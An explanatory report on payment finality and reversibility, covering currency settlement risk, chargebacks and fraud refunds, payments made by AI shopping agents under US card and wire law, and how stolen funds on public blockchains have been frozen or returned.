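In the third model, a system may respond to a member's failure by removing that member's trades and recalculating everyone else's totals, which is called an unwind. Like other cancellations, an unwind can spread the damage, because a broker that has already resold shares bought from the failed member still has to deliver them.

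### Currency trades without protection

The latest figures come from a survey that the Bank for International Settlements coordinated among dealers in 49 jurisdictions. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann and colleagues, 2026) reports how dealers settled an average of $14.2 trillion of obligations a day in April 2025.

| Method | Daily average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PvP | $5.2 trillion | 36% |
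| Between parts of the same banking group | $5.0 trillion | 35% |
| Netting two parties' trades before payment | $2.2 trillion | 15% |
| Through accounts where the dealer controls the timing | $0.5 trillion | 3% |
| Full payment each way, without protection | $1.4 trillion | 10% |

The three methods in the middle of the table reduce the risk but don't remove it. Netting, for example, reduced $2.2 trillion of obligations to $337 billion of payments, which still had to settle some other way. Timing control protects the dealer, who pays only after the customer has paid or posted collateral, but the customer may have no such control.

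The unprotected share, excluding trades within banking groups, fell from 32 per cent in 2006 to 15 per cent in 2025. Most of the improvement came from netting, while PvP's share rose only from 54 to 56 per cent. The market grew so much that the unprotected amount still rose slightly, from about $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion a day.

About a quarter of the unprotected trades could have used PvP. Conway and colleagues have only anecdotal explanations for why they did not, such as missed deadlines and the difficulty of keeping to a tight payment schedule. The other unprotected trades were ineligible for one or more of three reasons. By value, 57 per cent of them were with a party that had no access to a PvP system, 37 per cent were of a type the system did not accept, and 36 per cent were in a pair of currencies it did not cover.

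Many currency trades are ineligible for most PvP systems because they settle on the day they are made, and those systems require instructions the day before. Faster share settlement could make same-day currency trades more common. A foreign investor in US shares now has one business day to find the dollars, and may need to get them through a same-day currency trade, which has less protection than one settled through PvP.

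### Both transfers or neither

CLS needs accounts at 18 central banks to link payments in different currencies because each currency moves through a separate system. A single ledger that records both assets can link their transfers directly. This is called atomic settlement: one transaction contains both transfers, and the ledger carries out both or neither.

Suppose a shared ledger records bonds and digital dollars, and Ana wants to sell Ben a bond for $10,000. They both sign a single transaction that moves the bond to Ben and the money to Ana. The computers running the ledger check that Ana has the bond and Ben has the money. If he has only $9,000, the whole transaction fails and Ana keeps her bond. If both checks pass, the ledger records the two changes together, so neither of them ever has both the bond and the money.

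The drawback is that Ben must have all the money before he trades. In the stock market he could buy in the morning, sell something else in the afternoon, and pay only the difference at settlement. CLS runs a separate service, CLSNow, that works more like the ledger. It settles a currency trade immediately, but both sides must first fund it in full.

Netting saves a great deal of money. In 2023 CLS's *Liquidity benefits* put the saving in its main service at about 96 per cent. Members reduced the remainder to about 1 per cent of the total with "in/out swaps", pairs of trades that shrink what a bank owes inside CLS. One of the two trades settles outside CLS, which brings back some of the risk that CLS was built to remove. On its busiest day, 17 December 2025, CLS settled $22.9 trillion of payments with about $100 billion of funding, e-Forex reported. (CLS counts both currencies in each trade,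 so its totals are not comparable with the dealer survey's.)

These savings depend on having many trades to set against each other. In 2016, CLS's main session settled about 805,000 instructions on an average day, and netting alone reduced the funding needed to about 4 per cent of their value. Its same-day session settled about 170, and members had to fund 43 per cent of the value.

CLS estimates that banks would need almost $2 trillion more each day if they could net only with one partner at a time. Borrowing that much for a day at 4 per cent a year would cost about $220 million. Banks would need even more without netting, although the same money can settle several trades in a day.

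A ledger could recover some of the saving. If Ana owes Ben $100, Ben owes Carla $100 and Carla owes Ana $100, a program could settle all three debts in one transaction without anyone needing cash. But they would have to wait until all the trades were ready, and avoiding such waits is one of the main attractions of immediate settlement.

### A mistaken price also becomes final

Suppose Bank A's trader, selling €10 million for dollars, types a price of 1.01 instead of 1.10, and Bank B accepts. A will receive $10.1 million, which is $900,000 too little. Matching catches only differences between the two banks' instructions, and both contain the same wrong price, so CLS settles the trade. PvP ensures that A receives the $10.1 million but does not check whether that amount is right.

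Currency trades usually settle two business days after the banks agree on them, which gives A time to notice the mistake and ask B to cancel or reprice the trade. Some banks made such requests after the sterling crash of 2016. B can refuse, but A still has its euros while they argue. Under atomic settlement, B receives the euros almost at once, so A has to persuade B to return them.

DvP would only have guaranteed that the investor who sold 100 Accenture shares at a penny each received her $1. Atomic settlement would have made her position worse, because by the time the exchanges decided which trades to void, the buyer would have owned the shares for hours and might have sold them to someone else.

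A ledger program could refuse trades priced too far from a reference price, as stock exchanges do with price bands. It would have the same weaknesses as those bands, and it would need a trustworthy source for the reference price, which may not exist for a one-off deal between two AI agents.

### Two agents trading data for money

Suppose a farming company's agent wants to buy a month's access to rainfall data from a weather firm's agent for $500. If the buyer pays first, the seller may never grant access, which would leave the buyer in the same position as the banks that paid Herstatt. If the seller grants access first, the buyer may copy the data and never pay.

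Atomic settlement can solve this if the weather firm issues an access pass on a ledger that also holds the buyer's money. The firm's server admits whoever holds the pass, and one transaction swaps the pass for the $500, so neither agent can end up with both. But the ledger records only who owns the pass, so the swap still goes through if the server is down or the rainfall figures are wrong.

Selling the data as an encrypted file ties delivery more closely to the ledger. The weather firm first sends the locked file and a digital fingerprint of the key that opens it. A program releases the $500 only when the seller publishes a key that matches the fingerprint. A buyer who pays is sure to get the agreed key, but can't be sure the file holds real rainfall data. If the buyer's agent mistakenly offers $5,000, the program will exchange the key for $5,000 just as reliably.

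Agents without a shared ledger can limit the risk by dividing the deal into small parts. If the buyer pays $5 for each hundredth of the data, whoever goes first risks only $5, and the buyer can stop after the first bad batch. This works less well when most of the value is in one item, such as the answer to a single question.

Physical goods are harder because a ledger can't detect a delivery. If one agent buys 100 laptops from another, a program can hold back payment until a carrier or warehouse reports that they have arrived. A false report would then release the money even if the boxes didn't contain laptops. A ledger could instead swap the money for an electronic document that gives its holder the right to collect the laptops, but the buyer still wouldn't know what was in the boxes. Shipping also takes days, so the goods and the money can't change hands at the same moment, and buyers and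 sellers usually rely on escrow or on a right to a refund after payment.

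## Final and reversible payments

Suppose the farming company's agent pays $5,000 for rainfall data that should have cost $500. The company's chance of getting the extra $4,500 back depends partly on the weather firm's goodwill and partly on how the agent paid. Wires, cards and direct debits give the payer very different rights.

A wire is a single transfer from one bank to another, often of a large sum. In the US, many wires go through Fedwire, where the Federal Reserve moves money between accounts that banks hold with it. In a direct debit, the recipient collects money from the payer's account under a standing permission. Instant payments, such as those made through Britain's Faster Payments or Brazil's Pix, reach the recipient within seconds at any hour.

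| Method | When the recipient has the money | Who can take it back | Time limit | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire through Fedwire | For good, once the Federal Reserve credits the recipient's bank | Nobody, unless the receiving side agrees or a court orders it | None set | The sender |
| Credit card | Within days, subject to chargeback | The cardholder, through the bank that issued the card | Often 120 days | The merchant |
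| Consumer direct debit in the euro area | Within days, subject to refund | The payer, without giving a reason | Eight weeks, or 13 months if the payer never authorised it | The firm that collected the money |
| Faster Payments | For good, within seconds | Nobody, but a customer whom a fraudster tricked can claim from the bank | 13 months | The two banks, half each, if the claim succeeds |
| Pix | Within seconds, subject to a return after fraud or a technical failure | The payer's bank, on request | 80 days | The payer, if the money has gone |

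A chargeback starts when a customer complains to the bank that issued her credit card. Suppose she paid $80 for a kettle that never arrived. The bank credits her $80 and claims it from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim, for instance with a courier's proof of delivery, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, its bank usually bears the loss. Morriss and Korosec (2005), in *Private Dispute Resolution in the Card Context*, describe such procedures as private systems based on a web of contracts.

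US law also lets cardholders withhold payment for goods that were defective or never arrived. Quinn and Roberds argue that this is why card issuers can't promise merchants that every payment is final. An issuer that did would have to pay the merchant even when it could not collect from the cardholder.

Direct debits have the strongest refund rights because the recipient starts the payment. If an electricity company collects $900 instead of $90, the company has made the mistake, and the customer may not notice until the money has gone.

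Chargebacks and direct debit refunds reverse a payment by sending the money back in a second payment, without cancelling the original. Banks can therefore treat the transfers between themselves as final while their customers keep a right to a refund.

Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, argue that letting people choose between payment methods with different rules is often better than giving every method the same rules, because the method of payment is one of the terms of a deal. A buyer who wants time to inspect the goods might pay by cheque, which she can stop, instead of by debit card. They concede that many people don't know the rules and pay by whatever method is quickest at the till.

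### Why banks want finality

Suppose a baker owes a miller $100 and the miller owes a farmer $100. The miller pays the farmer by handing over the baker's written promise to pay. If this payment is final, the farmer bears the loss when the baker defaults. If it is reversible, the farmer can claim the $100 from the miller, who has to keep $100 in reserve until the baker has paid. In a chain of ten such debts, a default at one end could lead each person in turn to claim the money from the one who paid them.

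Kahn and Roberds, in *The Economics of Payment Finality* (2002), use a model of transferable debts like these to explain why trade needs finality rules. These rules set the moment when handing over one claim extinguishes another. This leaves fewer opportunities for default along the chain and lets everybody know in advance who will bear a loss.

Banks face the same problem with much larger sums. Suppose a bank with $60 million of capital receives $900 million for its customers in the morning, and by noon those customers have sent $880 million elsewhere. If the original senders could revoke their payments, the bank would need to find $900 million that afternoon and would have only $20 million of it left. It could claim the rest from its customers but might not recover it in time. If it could revoke its own payments too, it would survive by passing the shortage on to the banks it had paid.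 This is why New York's right of recall after Herstatt's failure worried banks abroad.

Banks need more liquidity to settle each payment immediately than to net their payments, but netting lets debts between them build up during the day. Kahn and Roberds (1999) consider this trade-off between the cost of liquidity and the cost of default the most critical one in designing a system for large payments.

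The main drawback of finality for everyday payments is that mistakes and fraud are harder to correct. Kahn and Roberds contrast cheques, which are only tentatively final and often leave the risk with one party, with cards, which are more final and tend to spread losses among the participants. They think new technology may improve the trade-off but will not remove the need for finality.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

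A bank can sometimes recover a wire transfer even after it is final, as Citibank did after a mistake in August 2020. The bank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan three years early, and most of it was Citibank's own money. Three people had approved the payment, although staff had ticked only one of the three boxes they needed to tick in the bank's software.

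Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. They relied on a New York rule called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed if it receives the money without knowing of any mistake. The rule protects finality, because otherwise a creditor could never be sure that a repayment was intentional.

A trial judge decided for the lenders in February 2021. In September 2022 an appeals court reversed that decision because the loan was not yet due and the lenders had ignored warning signs. Revlon was in financial trouble and had given no notice that it would repay early, so the lenders should have asked why they had received the full amount.

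Nobody revoked the wires while the courts decided whether the lenders owed Citibank a new payment of the same size. Citibank could afford two years of litigation, and it knew exactly who had the money. A household that sends its savings to a stranger usually has neither advantage.

### Refunds after an instant payment

After an instant payment, a fraudster can move the money through several accounts before the victim calls the bank. British banks respond by compensating the victim, while Brazilian banks try to find the money.

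Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that fraudsters use. Customers should normally get the money within five working days. Banks can deduct up to £100, and they can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable. According to the regulator, banks returned almost nine-tenths of the money lost in the cases that the rule covered during its early months. The rule covers only fraud, so someone who types the wrong account number or has a dispute with a genuine builder has no claim under it.

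In Brazil, the victim's bank asks for the money back through the special return mechanism, which until recently could recover money only from the first account that received it. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), victims recovered an average of 9.3 per cent of the contested money in 2025.

That is far below the British figure, but the two measure different things. British banks pay from their own funds, so they can pay even if the fraudster has spent the money. The Brazilian figure also covers all contested payments, while the British one excludes cases outside the rule.

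Brazil has since extended the search to later accounts. Under the new procedure:

1. The victim disputes the payment, and the victim's bank opens a recovery request.
2. The central bank's directory of Pix accounts traces where the money went and picks the transfers most likely to have carried it.
3. The banks that received those transfers block what is left in the accounts. They have up to seven days to decide whether each transfer was part of the fraud.
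4. If the transfers they confirm form an unbroken chain from the original payment, the victim's bank has 72 hours to start the refund.
5. The directory asks for money from one account after another until the victim has it all back or no accounts remain.

In the central bank's example, a victim has lost 1,000 reais and the fraudster's account is empty. One account further along the chain of transfers yields 200 reais, the next nothing and the next 50. The last has 800 reais blocked, and its bank returns the 750 still missing. The victim recovers the full amount, the best possible outcome, because the fraudster's helpers had left enough money in their accounts.

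The new version became compulsory on 2 February 2026. Gualter (2026), in *Versão 2.0 do mecanismo de devolução do PIX é obrigatória*, reported that banks would face no penalties until 10 May for failing to adopt it, and that it should allow refunds within 11 days of a dispute. The timetable in Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) set 11 May as the date for deeper tracing. The 9.3 per cent recovery rate therefore comes from the old version and can't show how well the new one works.

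Criminals can use a refund right to commit fraud. Exame's *Pix amplia prazo de estornos para evitar golpes* (2026) describes a common scam in which a criminal sends somebody 500 reais, claims it was a mistake, and asks for the money back at a different account. Once the recipient sends it, the criminal reports the original payment as fraud and gets another 500 reais through the return mechanism, which leaves the honest recipient 500 reais worse off.

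Since 1 September 2026, people in this position have had 80 days to contest the return instead of 30. Merchants can use the extra time to send invoices and proof of delivery (Neves, 2026, *Nova regra do Banco Central para o Pix começa a valer*). Banks must still review each case before returning any money.

Since October 2025, Brazilian banking apps have also had to let customers open disputes themselves, which Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026) presents as a way to speed up claims and recover more money. By March 2026 the central bank had decided that the first results called for a review, partly to prevent misuse. Pix carried 80 billion payments in 2025, according to a presentation by the central bank's president (Galipolo, 2026), so even a small rate of misuse would matter.

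### When a refund right is worth its cost

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the benefits of reversibility exceed its costs. Suppose 1 per cent of payments are wrong and the payers dispute all of them successfully. Another 0.3 per cent are correct, but the payers falsely dispute them and get their money back. Each dispute costs $25 to handle.

| Average per payment | $100 payment | $20 payment |
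|---|---|---|
| Money rightly returned (1% of the amount) | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Handling disputes (1.3% × $25) | $0.325 | $0.325 |
| Money wrongly returned (0.3% of the amount) | $0.30 | $0.06 |
| Total cost | about $0.63 | about $0.39 |

Reversibility is worthwhile at $100 but not at $20. In general, let w be the share of payments that are wrong, f the share that payers falsely dispute, c the cost of a dispute and A the amount. The right to reverse pays for itself if

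wA > (w + f)c + fA

which means that the amount has to exceed

A = c(w + f) / (w − f)

With the numbers above, the break-even amount is about $46. If false disputes are as common as real mistakes, no amount is large enough.

The calculation also assumes that every successful dispute recovers the whole sum. A system that rarely recovers the money still has to handle nearly as many complaints as one that usually does, so the break-even amount rises as recovery falls. If disputes of both kinds recovered only 9.3 per cent, as in Brazil in 2025, the break-even amount would be about $500.

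These sums count a dollar returned to the payer as a gain, although somebody else has lost it. That is reasonable if the loser is a thief, but less so if it is a shop that has already shipped the goods. The sums also leave out how the possibility of a refund changes people's behavior. Buyers may be more willing to try an unknown shop, and honest shops may take more care. But sellers may raise their prices or refuse risky customers, and buyers may check less before they pay.

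Under the formula, the case for reversibility gets stronger as the amount grows, yet wires carry some of the largest payments and are among the hardest to reverse. The formula's largest omission is that it treats each payment separately, leaving out what the recipient has already paid onward. If a bank receives $900 million and has passed on $880 million by noon, revoking the original payment could cost the bank's creditors far more than the mistake cost the sender.

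AI could make a right to reverse payments more or less worthwhile. If software cut the cost of a dispute from $25 to $1, the right to reverse a $20 payment would cost about $0.07 per payment and return $0.20. But cheaper disputes are also easier to file dishonestly. If false disputes then rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent of payments, the cost would rise to $0.22, more than the right returns.

Many forecasts of dispute numbers come from firms that sell dispute services, so they warrant caution. Musat (2026) cites one such forecast from Mastercard and its subsidiary Ethoca, which expect disputes worldwide to rise from almost 261 million in 2025 to 324 million in 2028.

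### When an AI agent makes the payment

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a flight for no more than $300. It books one for $290 with a one-hour connection, during which she has to clear customs and recheck her bags. She will almost certainly miss the second plane. The agent followed all her instructions, and the airline sold what the agent ordered.

The example of the connection comes from a legal analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. The prices are invented. US law gives the woman in the example different rights depending on how the agent paid.

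If a consumer's AI agent pays from her bank account or with her debit card, Regulation E applies. Under that rule, a consumer who gives somebody the means to pay on her behalf has authorised their payments, even those that exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank that the permission has ended. For example, if a man lends a friend his debit card to buy lunch and the friend buys a television, the bank can treat that purchase as authorised.

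Congress did not have AI agents in mind when it passed the underlying law in 1978. As Gillette and Walt quote it, an unauthorised transfer is one that "a person other than the consumer" starts without actual authority. A lawyer could argue that software isn't a person, but that would probably not help the traveller, since a bank could reply that the agent was her tool and that she had made the payment herself.

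If she paid by credit card, Regulation Z lets her dispute the payment as unauthorised, but she would probably lose because it is enough that the agent appeared to have authority. She can also dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This would help if the airline had cancelled the flight. It would help less with a bad connection, though she has an incentive to describe her disappointment as a failure of delivery.

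According to the Mondaq analysis, merchants will probably bear most of the losses from such claims. A merchant with too many chargebacks may also face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. Large merchants can make the company behind the agent accept some of this risk by contract, but most small ones lack the bargaining power.

Wires offer the least protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all the states have adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even an unauthorised one. Gillette and Walt note an exception for customers who can prove that the order came from someone they had not entrusted with such tasks. A company whose AI agent sent the wire would find that hard to prove. A company whose agent pays in stablecoins, which are digital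 tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars, generally has no chargeback right either.

Whatever the payment method, the traveller might still have a claim against the company that provides the agent. The law is unsettled, and the result would depend on what she asked for, how the agent interpreted her request and what records exist. Records would also help to show whether her agent misread its instructions, was taken over by a criminal or was impersonated by a criminal's agent. These cases can look alike early in a dispute but may end very differently, according to an October 2026 article on Mondaq.

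### Card networks' rules and American Express's promise

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance for payments by agents. Visa requires the company that provides an agent to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, limit the agent to what the user has delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme also relies on registered agents. A provider that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it when an agent exceeds its authority.

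In April 2026 American Express promised to go further and cover some of the losses itself. One of its executives, Luke Gebb, gave Digital Commerce 360 (2026) the example of a customer who asks for green shoes, but whose agent buys red ones that the shop won't take back. American Express would cover the customer's loss. According to Musat, the merchant would not face a chargeback, which seems fair because the shop sent what the agent ordered.

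The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are narrower than the example suggests. They cover only US cards, and they describe the protection as a future service. The agent must have registered with American Express and sent it a record of the purchase that the customer approved. The customer must first try to return the goods, if the shop accepts returns. American Express may refuse a claim if the customer's instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" shoes.

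A customer who asks for green shoes in size 8 for less than $100 therefore has a much better claim than one who leaves the choice to the agent. That is understandable, since nobody can verify whether a pair of shoes is the best. But people delegate partly to avoid specifying everything. The traveller with the bad connection might get nothing, because her flight matched the instructions she approved.

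If a criminal takes over the agent, American Express treats the payment as fraud rather than agent error, and the usual fraud protections apply. Kiplinger reported that no other card provider offered protection against an agent's mistaken purchases.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026. The agent fills a basket, and the user checks the items, the total and the card before approving the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number that the agent uses to pay. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). For now, only adults in the US who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible card can use the wallet.

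The token protects the card details but gives the user no new right to a refund. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that buyers keep their card's existing protections, such as those against defective goods, and that merchants still handle returns. OpenAI says in its terms that it is not a bank, card issuer, payment network, lender or merchant, according to ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026).

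Approving each basket prevents many mistakes, but it weakens the user's position if one gets through. Suppose a user wants green shoes, the basket shows red ones, and she approves it without looking closely. Human checks can fail, as they did when three people approved Citibank's payment. If the user disputes the purchase, the record of her approval gives everyone else a strong defence. If the basket shows green shoes and red ones arrive, the record supports her claim instead.

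OpenAI expects to let users delegate whole purchases later, within limits on spending, type of goods or time. ENSafrica points out that a fingerprint shows who instructed the agent, but not whether a purchase followed those instructions. Disputes will be about this much more often once users no longer approve each purchase.

Some agents will have the opposite problem of correct purchases not going through. Many shops have tuned their fraud systems to block automated buyers, so they may decline or cancel legitimate orders. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention and payment firms to help their systems recognise its agents.

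There is little experience with any of this so far. In April 2026 Gebb told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been "as many press releases" about such purchases as transactions.

If agents begin to buy on their own, many of their purchases may be small. An agent that pays $5 for each batch of data could make the same mistake 100 times before anyone notices. Disputing the payments one by one, at $25 each, would cost $2,500 to recover $500. A single dispute over all 100 would cost $25, but card rules mostly deal with one transaction at a time, and the payments may have gone to 100 sellers.

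## Transfers and liquidations on public blockchains

A public blockchain is a ledger of transfers that thousands of computers keep jointly, with no single company in charge. If an AI agent pays in bitcoin or ether, a customer who objects to the purchase can't complain to a bank, as she could if the agent had used her card.

### How a blockchain transfer becomes final

Suppose the farming company's agent means to pay the weather firm 0.1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and sends 10 by mistake.

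1. The agent's wallet software writes an instruction to move 10 ether to another address. It signs the instruction with a private key, a secret number that controls the company's address.
2. The software sends the instruction to the network.
3. A validator, one of the computers that take turns adding to the ledger, puts the transfer into a block with many others. The other validators check that the signature is correct and that the company has 10 ether. They can't check whether it meant to send that much.
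4. Other validators add further blocks on top of that one.

The company can sometimes replace an instruction before step 3 by sending a new one with a higher fee, but it usually has little time because Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. The transfer normally becomes final about 13 minutes later, once validators holding two-thirds of the ether deposited as security have voted for that version of the ledger. Validators who then voted for a conflicting version would lose their deposits.

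Bitcoin has no such moment, and a transfer only becomes less and less likely to disappear. Someone with a share q of the network's computing power, less than half, who starts z blocks behind can overtake the existing ledger with a probability of

(q / (1 − q))^z

With 10 per cent of the power and six blocks to make up, about an hour's worth, the chance is one in 530,000.

After that, only someone with the recipient's private key can send the money back. If the company knows who the recipient is, it can ask for the money or sue. If the agent typed an address that nobody controls, nobody can return the money.

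### Changing the ledger by agreement

The people who run a blockchain's computers can still change who owns what if enough of them agree. Companies that issue tokens on it can also often freeze those tokens. Four thefts show how much the results can vary.

| Theft | Who decided | Time taken | Share secured | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Everyone running Ethereum's software | 33 days | All, on one of two ledgers | The ledger split |
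| Cetus, 2025 | Sui's validators | A week | 73% | No later recipient lost money |
| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | Nine members of a council of 12 | About two days | 24% | A lending service had bad debts |
| Binance, October 2026 | Mainly the companies that issue stablecoins | Hours | 42%, frozen at first | Some frozen wallets were not the thieves' |

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million in ether. The program paid investors before it updated their balances, which let an attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly on 17 June 2016. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million, but the fund's rules prevented anyone from spending it for several weeks.

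Ethereum's developers used that time to write new software, which moved the ether to a program where investors could collect it. In an informal poll most votes favoured the change, but the voters held less than 6 per cent of all ether. The decision rested with the operators, who each chose on 20 July whether to run the new software. Those who refused kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

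The change reversed the theft but left it on the record, along with every transfer since, so nobody else's payments disappeared. Opponents objected that the program had done what its code allowed, and that people who had edited balances once could do it again.

Validators of Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, instead restored the chain to an earlier state after a $74 million theft from the lending service Tectonic on 30 August 2026. They discarded 11,000 blocks, or nearly two hours of transfers, according to *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026). Such a rewind removes honest transfers along with the theft. If a customer had sent $1,000 of tokens to an exchange during those two hours, sold them and withdrawn the dollars, the rewind would return his tokens without returning the exchange's dollars.

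### Validators who freeze a thief's money

Validators can freeze an address without changing the ledger by leaving its transfers out of every block. Sui's validators did this after an attacker took $223 million on 22 May 2025 from Cetus, an exchange that runs as a set of programs on the Sui blockchain. By then the attacker had moved about $61 million to Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The other $162 million was stuck in two accounts.

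Returning it was harder, because only the attacker could sign transfers from those accounts. The Sui Foundation, which supports the blockchain, organised a vote on a software upgrade that would let another address act as the attacker's for two transactions specified in advance. Validators' votes counted in proportion to their stake, the coins that they and their backers had deposited. More than half of the stake had to take part, and the foundation excluded its own stake. The vote opened on 27 May and closed two days later with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour.

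The money went to a wallet that required four of six keys to spend from. Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two keys each, so none of them could spend the money alone. Cetus planned to cover the rest of its users' losses from its own treasury and a loan from the foundation.

The frozen coins had never left the attacker's accounts, so recovering them took no money from innocent recipients. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares the vote with the one over the DAO, which had split Ethereum's community. Sui did not split, but its users learned that validators could move money without the owner's signature.

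Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a council of 12 that can intervene in an emergency. In April 2026 an attacker stole $292 million of a Kelp DAO token that represents ether. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026) reports that nine council members voted to act, and the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the attacker's reach. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that law enforcement had given the council information about the attacker's identity.

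Much of the damage had already spread to Aave, a lending program. The attacker had borrowed ether from it using stolen tokens as collateral, leaving it with about $190 million of bad debt. Other crypto firms gave or lent ether to help cover the shortfall, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*.

Arbitrum's members voted to add the frozen ether to that effort, but on 1 May a New York court had barred them from moving it. According to Unchained, families with over $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea were claiming the ether as North Korean property. Once the council had put the ether where a court could reach it, the theft's victims had to compete for it with other creditors of North Korea, the suspected thief.

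### Freezing stablecoins after the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, a large crypto exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. The possible responses depended on which coins they had taken.

The company that issues a stablecoin such as USDT or USDC can block all transfers from an address by adding it to a list. In the Binance theft, four issuers froze about $2.67 billion, but the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether that nobody could freeze in the same way, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*.

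Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, froze coins within hours and without waiting for a vote, but freezing coins doesn't return them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a claim to $1.1 billion of the stolen money 25 days after the theft, covering USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* reports that Circle told investigators it can't move blocked coins, so it has agreed to issue the same amount in new ones if a court orders forfeiture.

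Binance promised to cover its customers' losses from its own funds, so they did not have to wait for any of this, and their compensation did not depend on what happened to the stolen coins.

Some of the frozen wallets belonged to people other than the hackers, as Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*. Thieves have good reason to swap stablecoins for ether quickly, because no issuer can freeze ether. Suppose a trader sells a thief $50,000 of ether for USDC, not knowing where the USDC came from. If Circle freezes the USDC an hour later, the thief keeps the ether, and the freeze has moved the loss from Binance to the trader, who can't spend his $50,000.

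Validators had to freeze coins that had no issuer. On the Polygon blockchain, they blocked 46.6 million of its own coin, POL, from the Binance theft and 23.9 million from a separate theft at the betting market Polymarket, together worth about $6.5 million. One attacker offered a fee of about 219,450 POL (some $20,000) to get a transfer through, and reportedly also offered validators cash. Such a freeze lasts only as long as validators refuse these offers, so a Polygon Labs employee proposed a software change that would return the coins to their owners, according to CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026).

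### A token with a built-in dispute window

In all these cases people had to improvise after the theft. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) proposes deciding on the procedure beforehand. Most Ethereum tokens follow a standard called ERC-20. ERC-20R adds a period, for example four days, during which a victim can challenge a transfer.

An earlier design let the sender take the money back at any time within 30 days. A customer could therefore pay for a job and recall the payment on day 28, after the work was done. Under ERC-20R, the sender has to persuade judges:

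1. The victim submits evidence and a deposit.
2. A program picks judges at random from a pool, perhaps 12 of them. They take a day or two to decide whether to freeze the tokens. If they refuse, the victim loses the deposit.
3. Both sides present evidence, which may take weeks or months.
4. The judges either return the frozen tokens to the victim or release them.

Judges earn the same fee whichever way they vote. They could also vote without knowing who the other judges are, which would make them harder to bribe. The token's program itself checks the date of the transfer, so even corrupt judges can't reverse one older than four days.

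The thief has probably moved the tokens by the time of the freeze. The program freezes as much as it can in the first account and then follows the rest, starting with the most recent payment out of that account. Suppose a thief steals 100 tokens, sends 50 to Bruno and then 30 to Clara, and keeps 20. Bruno passes 40 to Dev. None of the four had any tokens before the theft.

| Account | Share of the missing 100 assigned to it | Frozen there | Passed on |
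|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Clara | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Bruno | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Dev | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The program has frozen all 100. Wang and colleagues prove that it always finds the full amount if no one has redeemed any of the tokens and no earlier freeze is in force.

The program may freeze the wrong person's tokens, though. Suppose Bruno has 10 tokens of his own and receives 10 stolen ones. He pays 10 to Dev and then 10 to Ella. The program freezes all 10 that Ella received and none of Dev's because Bruno paid her later. Wang and colleagues admit that this may seem unfair, but nobody can say which of Bruno's tokens were stolen. Splitting the freeze evenly between the recipients can leave the victim short in other cases.

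Recipients can protect themselves by waiting. Each account has two balances, one for tokens whose transfer might still be reversed and one for tokens past the four days. A seller who wants certainty can insist on the second kind. Swapping a recently received ERC-20R token for an ordinary one would therefore usually take four days, which is the design's main drawback. Two reversible tokens could be swapped at once, because if one side of the trade is reversed, the other can be too. Wang and colleagues expected this to push more tokens towards the new standard and called reversibility "viral".

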